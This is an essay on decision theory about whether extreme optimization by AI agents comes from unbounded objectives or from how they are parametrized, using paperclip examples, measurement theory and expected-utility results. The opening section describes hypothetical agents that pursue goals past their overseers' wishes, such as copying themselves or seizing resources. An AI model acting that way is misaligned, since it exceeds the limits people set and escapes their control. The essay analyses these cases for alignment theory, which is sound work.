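# Whether extreme optimization is a property of objectives or of their parametrization

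## The claim and the three things that can be rewritten

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, extreme optimization means pursuing a goal far past the point where the people who set it would have wanted to stop. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal has no limit on how many to make. Writers disagree about what causes extreme optimization. Part of the disagreement is mathematical, about whether the fault lies in the goal itself or only in the numbers used to express it.

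One camp blames extreme optimization on goals that have no upper limit. Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that unbounded goals risk "berserk" behaviour and proposes goals with a target range, like the one for body temperature. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends asking for exactly one paperclip, because the machine then gains nothing by subjugating humanity.

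The other camp answers that a ceiling on utility is easy to write down and may change nothing. A commenter on Pihlakas's post imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and builds a tireless copy of itself to raise the probability that they are there to 99.99%, then to 99.9999%. Another commenter, under Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), suggests a utility of n/(|n| + 1) for n paperclips, which never reaches 1 but still rises with every extra paperclip. If rewriting the numbers can add or remove a ceiling, boundedness starts to look like an artefact of notation.

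### Objectives, gambles and bounds

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, complete enough to settle everything the agent cares about. An objective, or utility function, gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Agents can seldom choose outcomes directly, so they choose gambles, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the orthodox way to compare gambles, which is by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If utility is the number of paperclips, a coin toss for 99 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 49.5.

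An objective u is bounded if some finite number M exceeds |u(x)| for every outcome x, and unbounded if no such M exists. "Bounded above" requires only that some finite number exceed u(x) for every x. An unbounded objective can still give every outcome a finite value. An exchange under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utilities, uses the example of counting paperclips, which is unbounded even though every pile contains a finite number. The essay treats "bounded" as meaning that utility has a maximum and a minimum, which is slightly off, because a bounded objective need not have a maximum. If n is the number of paperclips, n/(n + 1) rises with each paperclip but always stays below 1, so an agent with that objective always has a better outcome to pursue. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips does have a best outcome, though it may never be certain of having reached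 it.

The textbook definition also fits the physical world poorly. If only finitely many outcomes are possible, every objective is bounded, including the paperclip count. *Chaining the evil genie* partly concedes this when it describes the payoff from conquest as "nigh infinite, bounded only by the size of the universe". So people who blame unboundedness probably mean, more loosely, that the bound is too high to affect anything the agent might do, and calling it "too high" presupposes some scale.

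### Three kinds of relabelling

The reply about notation conflates changes to the value scale, the outcome coordinates, and the parameters that describe a policy or model.

The value scale consists of the numbers that express how good outcomes are. Relabeling it means replacing u with f(u), where f is a strictly increasing function. For example, let u = n, the number of paperclips, and f(u) = u/(u + 1). Piles of 9, 99 and 999 paperclips then have values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The piles and their order are unchanged, but the values now have a ceiling of 1. As long as the agent chooses only between certain outcomes, an observer can't tell which of the two objectives it has.

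With gambles, the result depends on whether f is applied before or after averaging. The coin toss for 99 paperclips or none averages 49.5 paperclips, so it beats nine for certain. It still wins if f is applied to those averages, by 0.98 to 0.9. But if f is applied to each outcome before averaging, the toss scores 0.495 and the certain nine scores 0.9. Commenters on Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) write the two procedures as g(E(U)) and E(g(U)), where E is the expectation. As Armstrong points out, the first cannot reverse the order of two policies if g is an increasing function. The second can produce an agent with different preferences.

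Outcome coordinates are the variables that describe what happened, such as a temperature, a number of paperclips, or the logarithm of that number. Rewriting them replaces x with g(x). This is easy to confuse with rewriting the utilities, because the same formula can be used for both. Suppose a pile of n paperclips has utility n, and we describe it by the coordinate y = n/(n + 1). The pile of 99 gets the label 0.99, and every possible pile now fits between 0 and 1, but the utility of the pile of 99 is still 99. In the new variable the objective is y/(1 − y), which is still unbounded, since renaming the outcomes doesn't change the set of utilities. The renaming does change how far out an outcome seems to lie, which matters for claims such as Stuart Russell's warning, quoted in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, that optimizers often set neglected variables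 to extreme values.

The remaining relabelling concerns parameters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its parameters are the numbers used to specify it. If a policy picks between two actions at random, the parameter can be the probability q of taking the first action or the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Both cover the same policies, except at q = 0 and q = 1, where the log-odds are infinite, and switching between them doesn't change the objective. But equal changes in q can be unequal changes in the log-odds: moving q from 0.50 to 0.51 shifts the log-odds by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 shifts them by 0.70. Anyone who calls an adjustment small, or says a policy is near the edge of its range, therefore has to say which parameter they mean.

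Of these rewritings, only changing the value scale can turn a bounded objective into an unbounded one. The other two matter because "extreme" usually describes outcomes or policies, and only sometimes utilities.

### Which statements survive

A statement is coordinate-free, or invariant, if it keeps its truth value under every allowed relabelling. Which statements are invariant therefore depends on which relabellings are allowed. Every statement is invariant if no relabelling is allowed, but hardly any are if any number can be substituted for another.

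Psychologists ran into this problem long before anyone worried about paperclips. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, wrote after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether anyone can measure human sensation. He proposed to sort scales by how much rewriting they tolerate:

| Scale | Example | What one may do to the numbers |
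| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Swap them freely, one for one |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Apply any increasing transformation |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive constant |

The transformation in the interval row is called a positive affine transformation. Further down the table, the numbers contain more information about the objects and can be rewritten in fewer ways.

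Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the idea into a definition by calling a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales it uses. Rizza (2025) describes these transformations as structure-preserving maps of the numbers onto themselves.

Temperature illustrates the definition. The number 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that the Celsius zero is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of 1.63. In kelvin, they are 333.15 and 303.15, a ratio of 1.10. This last ratio does not depend on the choice of unit, because the Kelvin scale's zero is not a convention and changing the size of the unit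 leaves ratios unchanged. Kelvin ratios are therefore like the length ratio in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where his arm is four times as long as his pencil however one measures.

Celsius and Fahrenheit can still be used to compare temperature differences, because the ratio of two differences is the same on both scales, even though the ratio of two temperatures is not. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95, and the ratio is also 0.95 in Celsius.

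Which transformations are admissible is an empirical question, not a choice for the person doing the calculation. Suppes and Zinnes remark that if Fahrenheit were special, some meteorological experiment would distinguish it from centigrade, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. We can apply the same test to utility by asking whether any choice would distinguish an agent with objective u from one with objective f(u).

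If the numbers only rank outcomes that are certain, they don't establish whether the objective is bounded. Richard de Neufville explains in a lecture at MIT that such a value function can show which alternative comes first but not that it is twice as valuable as the next, so any increasing transformation of it is equally good. Whether the objective is bounded therefore depends on the choice of scale, just as "twice as hot" does in Celsius.

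Gambles can distinguish a maximizer of expected u from a maximizer of expected f(u), because the two rank nine certain paperclips and a coin toss for 99 differently. Suppes and Zinnes list cardinal utility, the kind whose differences carry information, beside temperature as an interval scale. Such a scale allows u to be replaced by au + b for any positive a, which keeps a bounded utility bounded: if |u| never exceeds M, then |au + b| never exceeds aM + |b|. Expected utility is a mean, and Stevens notes that a case at the mean of a distribution is sure to stay there only under linear transformations, while the case at the median stays there under every order-preserving one.

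The definition requires invariance under changes of scale, which may be necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Suppes and Zinnes suggest that statements in classical mechanics should also be invariant under a switch to a coordinate system in uniform motion. That switch changes how one describes the world and involves no value scale, so the test isn't limited to utilities. It can also be applied to any claim that an agent pushes some quantity to an extreme.

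### An order for 100 paperclips

Suppose an order for 100 paperclips succeeds with probability p = 1 − exp(−r) when an agent spends r units of resources on it. The agent cares only about the order, so it has no other use for the resources. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, the expected utility of spending r is p. Each additional 2.3 units cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

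| Resources spent, r | Probability of success, p | Probability of failure | Log-odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 4.99 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 20.00 |

The objective "maximize p" is bounded, since no probability exceeds 1, while "maximize r" is unbounded. Because r = −log(1 − p) increases with p, the two objectives give the same ranking of all plans that fix their spending in advance. Under either objective more is always better, so an agent with a finite budget spends all of it.

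The jump from 99.99% to 99.9999% that worried the commenter raises p by less than 0.01 percentage points, but it takes r from 9.2 to 13.8, which is about 50% more spending. People who call the agent's behaviour extreme are thinking of the left-hand column.

The example is ambiguous because r can have all three roles. It is a rewritten value scale for plans, a coordinate of the outcome (the quantity of resources spent), and the parameter that sets the agent's policy. Someone who says that p and r are "the same objective in different notation" may be referring to any of these.

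The example shows that a ceiling on utility is not enough by itself to restrain an agent. Nothing in the example counts against spending, so maximizing the bounded objective leads to as much spending as maximizing the unbounded one. The ceiling still matters when the amount spent is random, because the two objectives are equivalent only for plans that fix the amount. If a coin toss decides between spending nothing and spending 10, the average of r is 5, so an agent that maximizes expected r is indifferent between the toss and spending 5 for certain. An agent that maximizes p prefers to spend 5 for certain, because that succeeds more than 99% of the time, while the toss succeeds about 50% of the time.

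Whether extremity belongs to the objective or to its description may therefore depend on what a relabelling must preserve. If it must preserve only the ranking of fixed plans, p and r are interchangeable, but they are not if it must also preserve how the agent weighs probabilities. A relabelling could also be required to preserve a baseline or a metric. A result can count as rare against a baseline, such as the chance that the order would have succeeded had the agent done nothing. A metric defines the distance between two outcomes or two policies, and "far" has no definite meaning without one.

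## Turning a bounded utility into an unbounded one

Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips it ends up with. Its utility could be the number of paperclips, n, which is unbounded. It could also be the bounded function n/(n + 10), which is 0 for no paperclips, 0.5 for 10 and 0.995 for 2,000, and stays below 1 for any number of paperclips.

If the agent knows exactly what each option will bring, these two formulas express the same objective, because they rank all piles the same way. Solving v = n/(n + 10) for n reverses the step and turns the capped score v back into n = 10v/(1 − v), which has no upper bound.

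A utility function is ordinal if its numbers only rank outcomes. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, the ordinalists in economics wanted to stop treating utility as a numerical magnitude, which would have left expected utility theory with no magnitudes to average. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than an ordering. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

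### What choices between gambles reveal

Now offer the agent either 10 clips for certain or a 1% chance of 2,000 clips, with nothing the other 99% of the time.

| What the agent averages | 10 clips for certain | 1% chance of 2,000 clips | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count, n | 10 | 20 | Gamble |
| Capped score, n/(n + 10) | 0.5 | 0.00995 | Certain clips |

The formulas rank all certain outcomes in the same order, but they rank this gamble differently. Going from 10 clips to 2,000 adds 1,990 to the count but only 0.495 to the capped score, which is too small a gain to make up for a 99% chance of getting nothing.

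An observer could measure the disagreement by adjusting the chance of winning until the agent is indifferent. An agent that maximizes the expected count is indifferent at 0.5%, because 0.5% of 2,000 is 10, while one that maximizes the expected capped score is indifferent at about 50.25%. These percentages describe behaviour, so a change of notation doesn't affect them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes this general. It applies to an agent that can compare any two gambles and whose preferences never run in a circle. The preferences must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that an agent that prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after both have the same chance of being replaced by some third gamble. For any such agent there is a utility function u whose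 expectation ranks gambles as the agent does. The functions that do this are exactly the positive affine transformations of u, which have the form au + b with a > 0. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) proves both the existence of u and this uniqueness result.

The uniqueness follows from the break-even probabilities. Suppose that u and w are both utility functions whose expectations rank gambles as the agent does. Take an outcome x that lies between a worse outcome c and a better outcome b. Let q be the probability at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives b with probability q and c otherwise. Then u(x) = q·u(b) + (1 − q)·u(c), and the same equation holds for w. Solving both for q gives

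q = (u(x) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)) = (w(x) − w(c)) / (w(b) − w(c)).

With b and c held fixed, w(x) must equal a positive constant times u(x), plus another constant. The same argument, with the roles exchanged, applies to outcomes better than b or worse than c.

Utilities that are unique to this degree are called cardinal. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves 2017) calls a quantity cardinal if ratios of its differences are meaningful. The step from 10 clips to 2,000 is 199 times as large as the step from 0 to 10 by the count, but 0.99 times as large by the capped score. Each ratio gives the odds against winning at which the bet breaks even. A 0.5% chance of winning means odds of 199 to 1 against, and a 50.25% chance means odds of 0.99 to 1.

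The capped score still has a ceiling after any positive affine transformation. So for an agent that maximizes expected utility, having a bounded utility function is a fact about the agent, and we could even define it by the gambles the agent accepts, without mentioning numbers.

### Changing the averaging rule as well

The uniqueness result assumes that the agent averages its utilities in the ordinary way. Without that assumption, the rewriting works again.

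Let V be the uncertain value of a gamble and let f be a continuous increasing function. The f-mean of V applies f to every possible value, takes the ordinary expectation E, and then undoes f:

M(V) = f⁻¹(E[f(V)]).

If f is the logarithm, this is the geometric mean. An even chance of 1 or 100 has an ordinary mean of 50.5 and a geometric mean of 10. If f only multiplies by a positive constant and adds a constant, the result is the ordinary mean, because undoing f removes both constants.

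The rewriting works because ranking gambles by the f-mean of v is the same as ranking them by the ordinary expectation of u = f(v). This result is the f-utility theorem, which comes from a post on the forum LessWrong. It holds because f is increasing, and therefore so is f⁻¹. The f-mean of v is f⁻¹(E[f(v)]), so gamble A has a higher f-mean than gamble B exactly when A has a higher E[f(v)], which is the expectation of u.

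For the paperclips, let v be the capped score and let f(v) = 10v/(1 − v), which converts it back to the count. The certain 10 clips have a capped score of 0.5, so their f-mean is also 0.5. For the gamble, f converts the possible scores of 0.995 and 0 into counts of 2,000 and 0. The expected count is 20, so the gamble's f-mean is f⁻¹(20) = 20/30, or about 0.67. An agent that ranks options by the f-mean of the capped score therefore takes the gamble, just like an agent that maximizes the expected count.

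The next table, which starts from the capped score v each time, separates transforming before the averaging from transforming after it.

| Procedure | 10 clips for certain | 1% chance of 2,000 clips | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average v: E[v] | 0.5 | 0.00995 | Certain clips |
| Average v, then apply f: f(E[v]) | 10 | 0.10 | Certain clips |
| Apply f, then average: E[f(v)] | 10 | 20 | Gamble |
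| Apply f, average, then undo f: f⁻¹(E[f(v)]) | 0.5 | 0.67 | Gamble |

The results in the first and last rows can never exceed 1, while those in the middle rows have no upper limit. The first two rows lead to one choice and the last two to the other, so whether the agent gambles depends on whether f is applied before the averaging, not on whether the final numbers have an upper limit. The 0.10 in the second row is the guaranteed number of clips that an agent with the capped score would accept in place of the gamble, so even an agent with a bounded utility can report its valuations on an unbounded scale.

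An agent that uses the f-mean is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standards. It has the same preferences as an agent that maximizes expected u, so it satisfies their axioms whenever that agent does.

The rewriting also can't remove the problems that unbounded utilities cause. Consider a gamble that pays 2 clips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected count, so the expected count is infinite. Every prize has a capped score below 1, but computing the f-mean requires inverting f at infinity, which corresponds to no number of clips. Setting the f-mean to 1 in such cases would rank this gamble equal to one with every prize doubled.

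So the reply that any bounded objective can be rewritten as an unbounded one is right if the rewriter may choose both the scale and the averaging rule, but not if the agent must maximize the ordinary expectation of whatever utility it is given.

### Whether the ordinary expectation is privileged

Someone could object that the ordinary expectation is also a convention, and that there is no special reason to prefer the utilities that go with it. Welfare economists have argued about this since the 1970s in a dispute over utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

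In 1955, John Harsanyi proved the theorem behind the dispute. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles and society's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that society prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does. These assumptions imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Harsanyi concluded that he had given utilitarianism a new foundation, and Amartya Sen replied that Harsanyi had proved something much weaker.

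Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, find two objections in this reply and in John Weymark's later commentary on it. One, which they call Sen's point, is that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose under risk and may not measure how well off they are. Suppose Ann's and Bob's well-being is given by a count, like the number of clips, but both are cautious and choose between gambles by the capped score. Society can give them 10 units each, or give Ann nothing and Bob 2,000. The capped scores sum to 1 for the equal division and 0.995 for the unequal one, so Harsanyi's sum favours the equal division. But total well-being is 20 under the equal division and 2,000 under the unequal one, so a utilitarian would choose the unequal division.

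The other objection, which they call Weymark's reminder, is about the form of the sum. A preference over gambles is only an ordering of gambles, so any increasing function of expected utility represents it equally well. Suppose Ann's expected utility is 2 and Bob's is 3, so society's is their sum, 5. If we replace every expected utility x, including society's, with 2ˣ, Ann has 4, Bob has 8 and society has 32. All the preferences are unchanged, but society's utility is now the product of Ann's and Bob's instead of the sum. Weymark attached no significance to the sum because "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

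Weymark's transformation is applied after the averaging, like the one that turns the expected count into the f-mean in the last row of the table. Capping expected utility in this way doesn't change any choice, so it gives no reason to think that such a ceiling would restrain an agent. Sen's point concerns the quantity being averaged. It is more troubling for anyone who wants to infer an agent's values from its bets, because the same caution could come from values that level off or from a dislike of risk.

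Fleurbaey and Mongin think Harsanyi's argument is incomplete but can be repaired. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, including enough diversity in people's preferences, they prove that the well-being numbers must be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

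The central step is easy to see with two people. Let a and b be their levels of well-being, and let f₁(a) and f₂(b) be their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, scaled so that society's utility is their sum. Because society also ranks certain outcomes by a + b, its utility must be some function f of that total:

f(a + b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b).

Moving an amount h of well-being from the second person to the first leaves the total unchanged, so f₁(a + h) − f₁(a) must equal f₂(b) − f₂(b − h). The left side depends only on a and h, and the right side only on b and h, so neither can depend on a or b. An extra unit of well-being therefore adds the same amount to a person's utility at every level, and both functions are straight lines with the same slope. Ann and Bob's capped scores don't meet this condition, which is why the two ways of adding up disagreed about the unequal division.

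Greaves defends Harsanyi without extra axioms, and objects to this repair because it presupposes a definite scale of well-being that exists apart from anyone's attitude to gambles. She thinks that before the 1940s the word "well-being" was indeterminate between several scales that put lives in the same order but differed in the sizes of the differences between them. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. Harsanyi could therefore stipulate that "well-being" means what the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale measures, just as a physicist may stipulate that "mass" means rest mass. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves compared utility to temperature, for which any scale that preserved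 the order from colder to hotter would do until better thermometry narrowed the choice.

Greaves also considers two other ways to fix the scale. One is to count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, and the other is to use whatever physical quantity in the brain happiness turns out to depend on. She sees no particular reason to expect either to measure how much a change matters to someone. The von Neumann-Morgenstern scale has at least some connection with importance, because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which gains. She calls the quarrel over the word's meaning "a semantic storm in a teacup", and her own verdict on it is tentative.

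John Broome had earlier claimed that expected utility theory is cardinal in its own right. He argued that a preference ordering leaves out part of the theory, the operation of mixing gambles, such as tossing a coin to decide between two of them. Weymark (2004), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, replies that his and Sen's criticism survives when this operation is included. The f-mean suggests why it might. If we represent gambles by their expected utilities, an equal mix of two gambles gets the ordinary average of their numbers. If we represent them by an increasing function of expected utility, the mix gets an f-mean of their numbers. Both scales represent mixing, although the arithmetic is more awkward with the second. In the later version of the article, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory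 that he and Sen had ignored, but he still denies that it gives a compelling normative reason to treat utility as cardinal.

The latest contribution to the dispute is *Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich 2026), published in *Economic Theory*. The 2025 working paper version describes von Neumann-Morgenstern utility as a hybrid of a person's welfare and their attitude to risks in welfare. It argues that Harsanyi's theorem tacitly makes society neutral towards such risks even when its members aren't.

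All sides accept the uniqueness theorem but disagree about whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measure anything besides choices. Choices are enough to predict whether an agent will stake everything on a small chance of a huge prize, and for that purpose the ordinary expectation deserves special status because it puts all the information about those choices into one function. The case for that status is weaker when someone wants to know how much the agent values the prize.

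### When something else is added to the objective

Choosing between gambles gives the utility scale a meaning, but so does adding a cost, even when there are no gambles.

The earlier order for 100 paperclips succeeds with probability p = 1 − exp(−r) when the agent spends r units. Without a cost, the agent spent its whole budget whether it maximized p or r. If each unit costs 0.01, one agent maximizes p − 0.01r and the other maximizes r − 0.01r.

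The first agent keeps buying units as long as each one adds more to p than it costs. p rises at a rate of exp(−r), which falls to 0.01 when r is ln 100, or about 4.6. The agent stops there, with a 99% chance of filling the order. The second agent's objective simplifies to 0.99r, so that agent never has a reason to stop.

| Resources spent, r | p − 0.01r | r − 0.01r | −log(1 − (p − 0.01r)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
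| 1 | 0.622 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.920 | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| 4.6 | 0.944 | 4.55 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 9.90 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 19.80 | 1.61 |

The transformation from p to r was harmless before, but the objective now subtracts a cost from the benefit, so transforming the benefit alone changes the trade-off between them. Going from 4.6 units to 5.6 raises p by only 0.006, which is less than the added cost of 0.01, but it raises r by 1. The last column shows a harmless way to rewrite the objective, by subtracting the cost first and then transforming the result. Its values have no ceiling in principle, but they still peak at 4.6 units.

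Once there is a cost, even a positive affine transformation can change behaviour if it applies to only one of the terms. An agent that maximizes 100p − 0.01r spends 9.2 units, twice as much as before, although maximizing 100p alone is equivalent to maximizing p alone. An agent that maximizes ap − cr spends log(a/c) units if a is greater than c, and nothing otherwise, so each tenfold increase in a above c adds 2.3 units. Fleurbaey and Mongin's utilitarian faces the same restriction and can change the scale of one person's well-being only by multiplying everyone's by the same constant. The same problem arises in training AI systems whenever a designer combines a reward with a penalty.

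The ceiling on p helps here because it limits how much the agent can gain. If the benefit lies between 0 and 1 and each unit used carries a penalty of 0.01, using more than 100 units is always worse than using none, whatever the curve's shape. But an unbounded benefit can also lead an agent to stop. If the benefit were log(1 + r), which grows more and more slowly, the agent would stop at 99 units. A ceiling guarantees a stopping point when the total penalty keeps rising, but so does any benefit whose growth per unit eventually falls below the penalty per unit and stays there.

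Scale also matters to claims that one utility is close to another. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, ask how far an agent that nearly satisfies the axioms of expected utility can be from an expected-utility maximizer. Their motivating case is a version of the Allais paradox. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most respondents preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Holding both preferences violates independence, because each gamble in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first. In a standard model of such behaviour, raising the 25% chance to 27% is enough to reverse the second preference, so the violation is small when measured in probabilities.

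To turn this into a theorem, they give each gamble a score between 0 and 1. The agent finds the gamble as good as getting the best prize with that probability and the worst prize otherwise. Under expected utility, the score of a mixture of two gambles must be the corresponding weighted average of their scores. If the agent's scores for mixtures always differ from this average by less than ε, then some expected-utility function is close to a utility function that fits the agent's actual preferences. For a gamble with k possible prizes, where k is at least 2, the two functions differ by less than (k − 1)ε. If ε is 0.02, the difference is less than 0.02 for two prizes and less than 0.04 for three.

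Chambers and Echenique call the exercise "meaningless without some canonical normalization", because relabelling the utilities could make the gap arbitrarily large or small. Multiplying both functions by 1,000 would turn a gap of 0.02 into 20 without changing behaviour. They therefore require both functions to run from 0 to 1 and to give every certain prize the same value.

They also note that economists distrust approximate optimization because it is unavoidably cardinal. The paperclip order shows how much the choice of score can matter. Suppose resources are free again, the budget is 20 units, and an agent will accept any plan within 0.01 of the best score it could get. Spending 4.61 units is enough if the score is p, but the agent has to spend at least 19.99 if the score is r.

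## What boundedness changes in an agent's choices

An agent that maximizes the expected count will give up 10 certain paperclips for a 1% chance of any pile above 1,000. The agent with the capped score, n/(n + 10), refused a 1% chance of 2,000 clips and would refuse the same chance of a pile of any size, because the gamble's expected score is always less than 0.01, while 10 certain clips score 0.5.

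### A definition without utilities

This kind of refusal can define boundedness without mentioning utilities. In *The St. Petersburg paradox*, Aumann (1977) argued that utilities should be bounded, and Lehmann summarizes the argument in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If your utility is unbounded, then for any probability above zero, however small, there is some prize for which you would trade a long and happy life for that chance of winning it and immediate death otherwise. Aumann thought this very unreasonable.

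More generally, take a good outcome g, a worse outcome d and a probability λ. An expected-utility maximizer will give up g for a gamble that yields a prize c with probability λ, and d otherwise, if

u(c) > u(d) + (u(g) − u(d))/λ.

The right-hand side grows as λ shrinks but stays finite, so if u has no ceiling, some prize always exceeds it. If u has a lowest ceiling M, no prize is good enough once λ is at or below

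λ* = (u(g) − u(d)) / (M − u(d)).

This cutoff is a ratio of utility differences, so it doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale. For the agent with the capped score and 10 certain clips, the cutoff is 0.5.

The cutoff also makes precise the complaint that a ceiling is too high to matter. If we replace the 10 in the capped score with a trillion, the cutoff for 10 clips falls to about one in a hundred billion. The agent's utility still never reaches 1, but the agent would give up its 10 clips for a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough pile.

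An agent can value each extra clip less than the last and still have no cutoff. The gamble with an infinite expected count in the previous section is the St. Petersburg game, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Gabriel Cramér suggested two remedies in 1728. One was to assume that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from a larger sum than from 10 or 20 million coins, which puts a ceiling on utility. The other was to value a sum by its square root, which has no ceiling but gives the game a finite value. But with prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on, the square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again.

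### Christiano's impossibility argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines unboundedness by an endless sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent would swap any prize in the sequence for a coin toss between the next prize and some fixed poor outcome. For an expected-utility maximizer, the definition is equivalent to Aumann's pattern. Christiano proves that no preferences can satisfy all of these conditions:

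- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of prizes of the kind just described.
- Dominance: suppose two gambles each lead to further gambles, with matching probabilities. If every further gamble in one is worse than its counterpart in the other, the whole is worse too. This holds even if there are infinitely many of them.

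The conflict appears when the poor outcome is no clips and the prizes are 1, 3, 9, 27 clips and so on. An agent that maximizes the expected number of clips would swap any of these prizes for a coin toss between the next one and no clips. Suppose the agent has a lottery ticket and can plan a swap for every possible result.

| Result of the lottery | Probability | Swap for a coin toss between |
| --- | --- | --- |
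| Nothing | 1/2 | Nothing and 1 clip |
| 1 clip | 1/4 | Nothing and 3 clips |
| 3 clips | 1/8 | Nothing and 9 clips |
| 9 clips | 1/16 | Nothing and 27 clips |
| ... | ... | ... |

Every swap is an improvement, so by dominance the agent prefers the ticket with the swaps to the original ticket. But with the swaps, the chance of getting 1 clip is half of 1/2, the chance of getting 3 clips is half of 1/4, and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of getting nothing. These are the same probabilities as on the original ticket. The agent therefore prefers the ticket to itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

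The agent with the capped score avoids the contradiction because it eventually refuses to swap. It would swap 1 clip for a coin toss for 3, and 3 clips for a toss for 9. But it would keep 9 clips, which score 0.47, over a toss for 27, which scores 0.36. Any expected-utility maximizer with a cap on its utility has to refuse at some point, since its utilities can't keep doubling. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can compare every pair of gambles, so the contradiction can't come from the choice of value scale.

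If prizes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough. It requires only that if every gamble in a mixture is worse than some outcome, the mixture is also worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. Suppose a ticket gives a gain of 1 clip with probability 1/2, a loss of 3 with probability 1/4, a gain of 9 with probability 1/8, a loss of 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair each gain with the loss that follows it, every pair is bad on balance, starting with 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the ticket is worse than nothing. If we set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain that follows it, every pair is good on balance, starting with −0.75 + 1.125 = 0.375, so the same ticket is also better than nothing.

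Outside expected utility theory, an agent can show Christiano's pattern without Aumann's. Christiano describes an agent with only three possible outcomes, one of which it values infinitely more than the others. It will take any chance of that outcome, however small. This violates continuity, but the agent has no endless sequence of prizes and runs into no contradiction. Lehmann defends preferences like these with the example of a patient who has weeks to live and would choose surgery for any chance of a long and happy life. Aumann's argument does not apply to this patient, because no prize is worth risking something of infinite value.

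### Making extreme prizes improbable enough

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities, but he admits that they are a fact about someone's preferences, which may not change in response to an argument. Several commenters on his post would rather restrict the gambles. In the lottery above, the prizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If the probabilities shrink fast enough, an unbounded utility causes no trouble. Suppose the agent gets 2 clips with probability 3/4, 4 clips with probability 3/16, 8 clips with probability 3/64, and so on. The expected count is 3 clips, and all the piles above 1,024 contribute a total of about 0.003 clips to it.

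Wakker turns this reply into a theorem in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993). Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but they also force utility to be bounded, which Savage hadn't foreseen. Wakker traces this to the requirement that the agent be able to compare all possible acts, including those with infinite expected utility. Without that requirement, utility can be unbounded as long as every act under consideration has finite expected utility. The main condition is that cutting off the prizes above a high enough level changes an act's value by as little as we like, as with the piles above 1,024.

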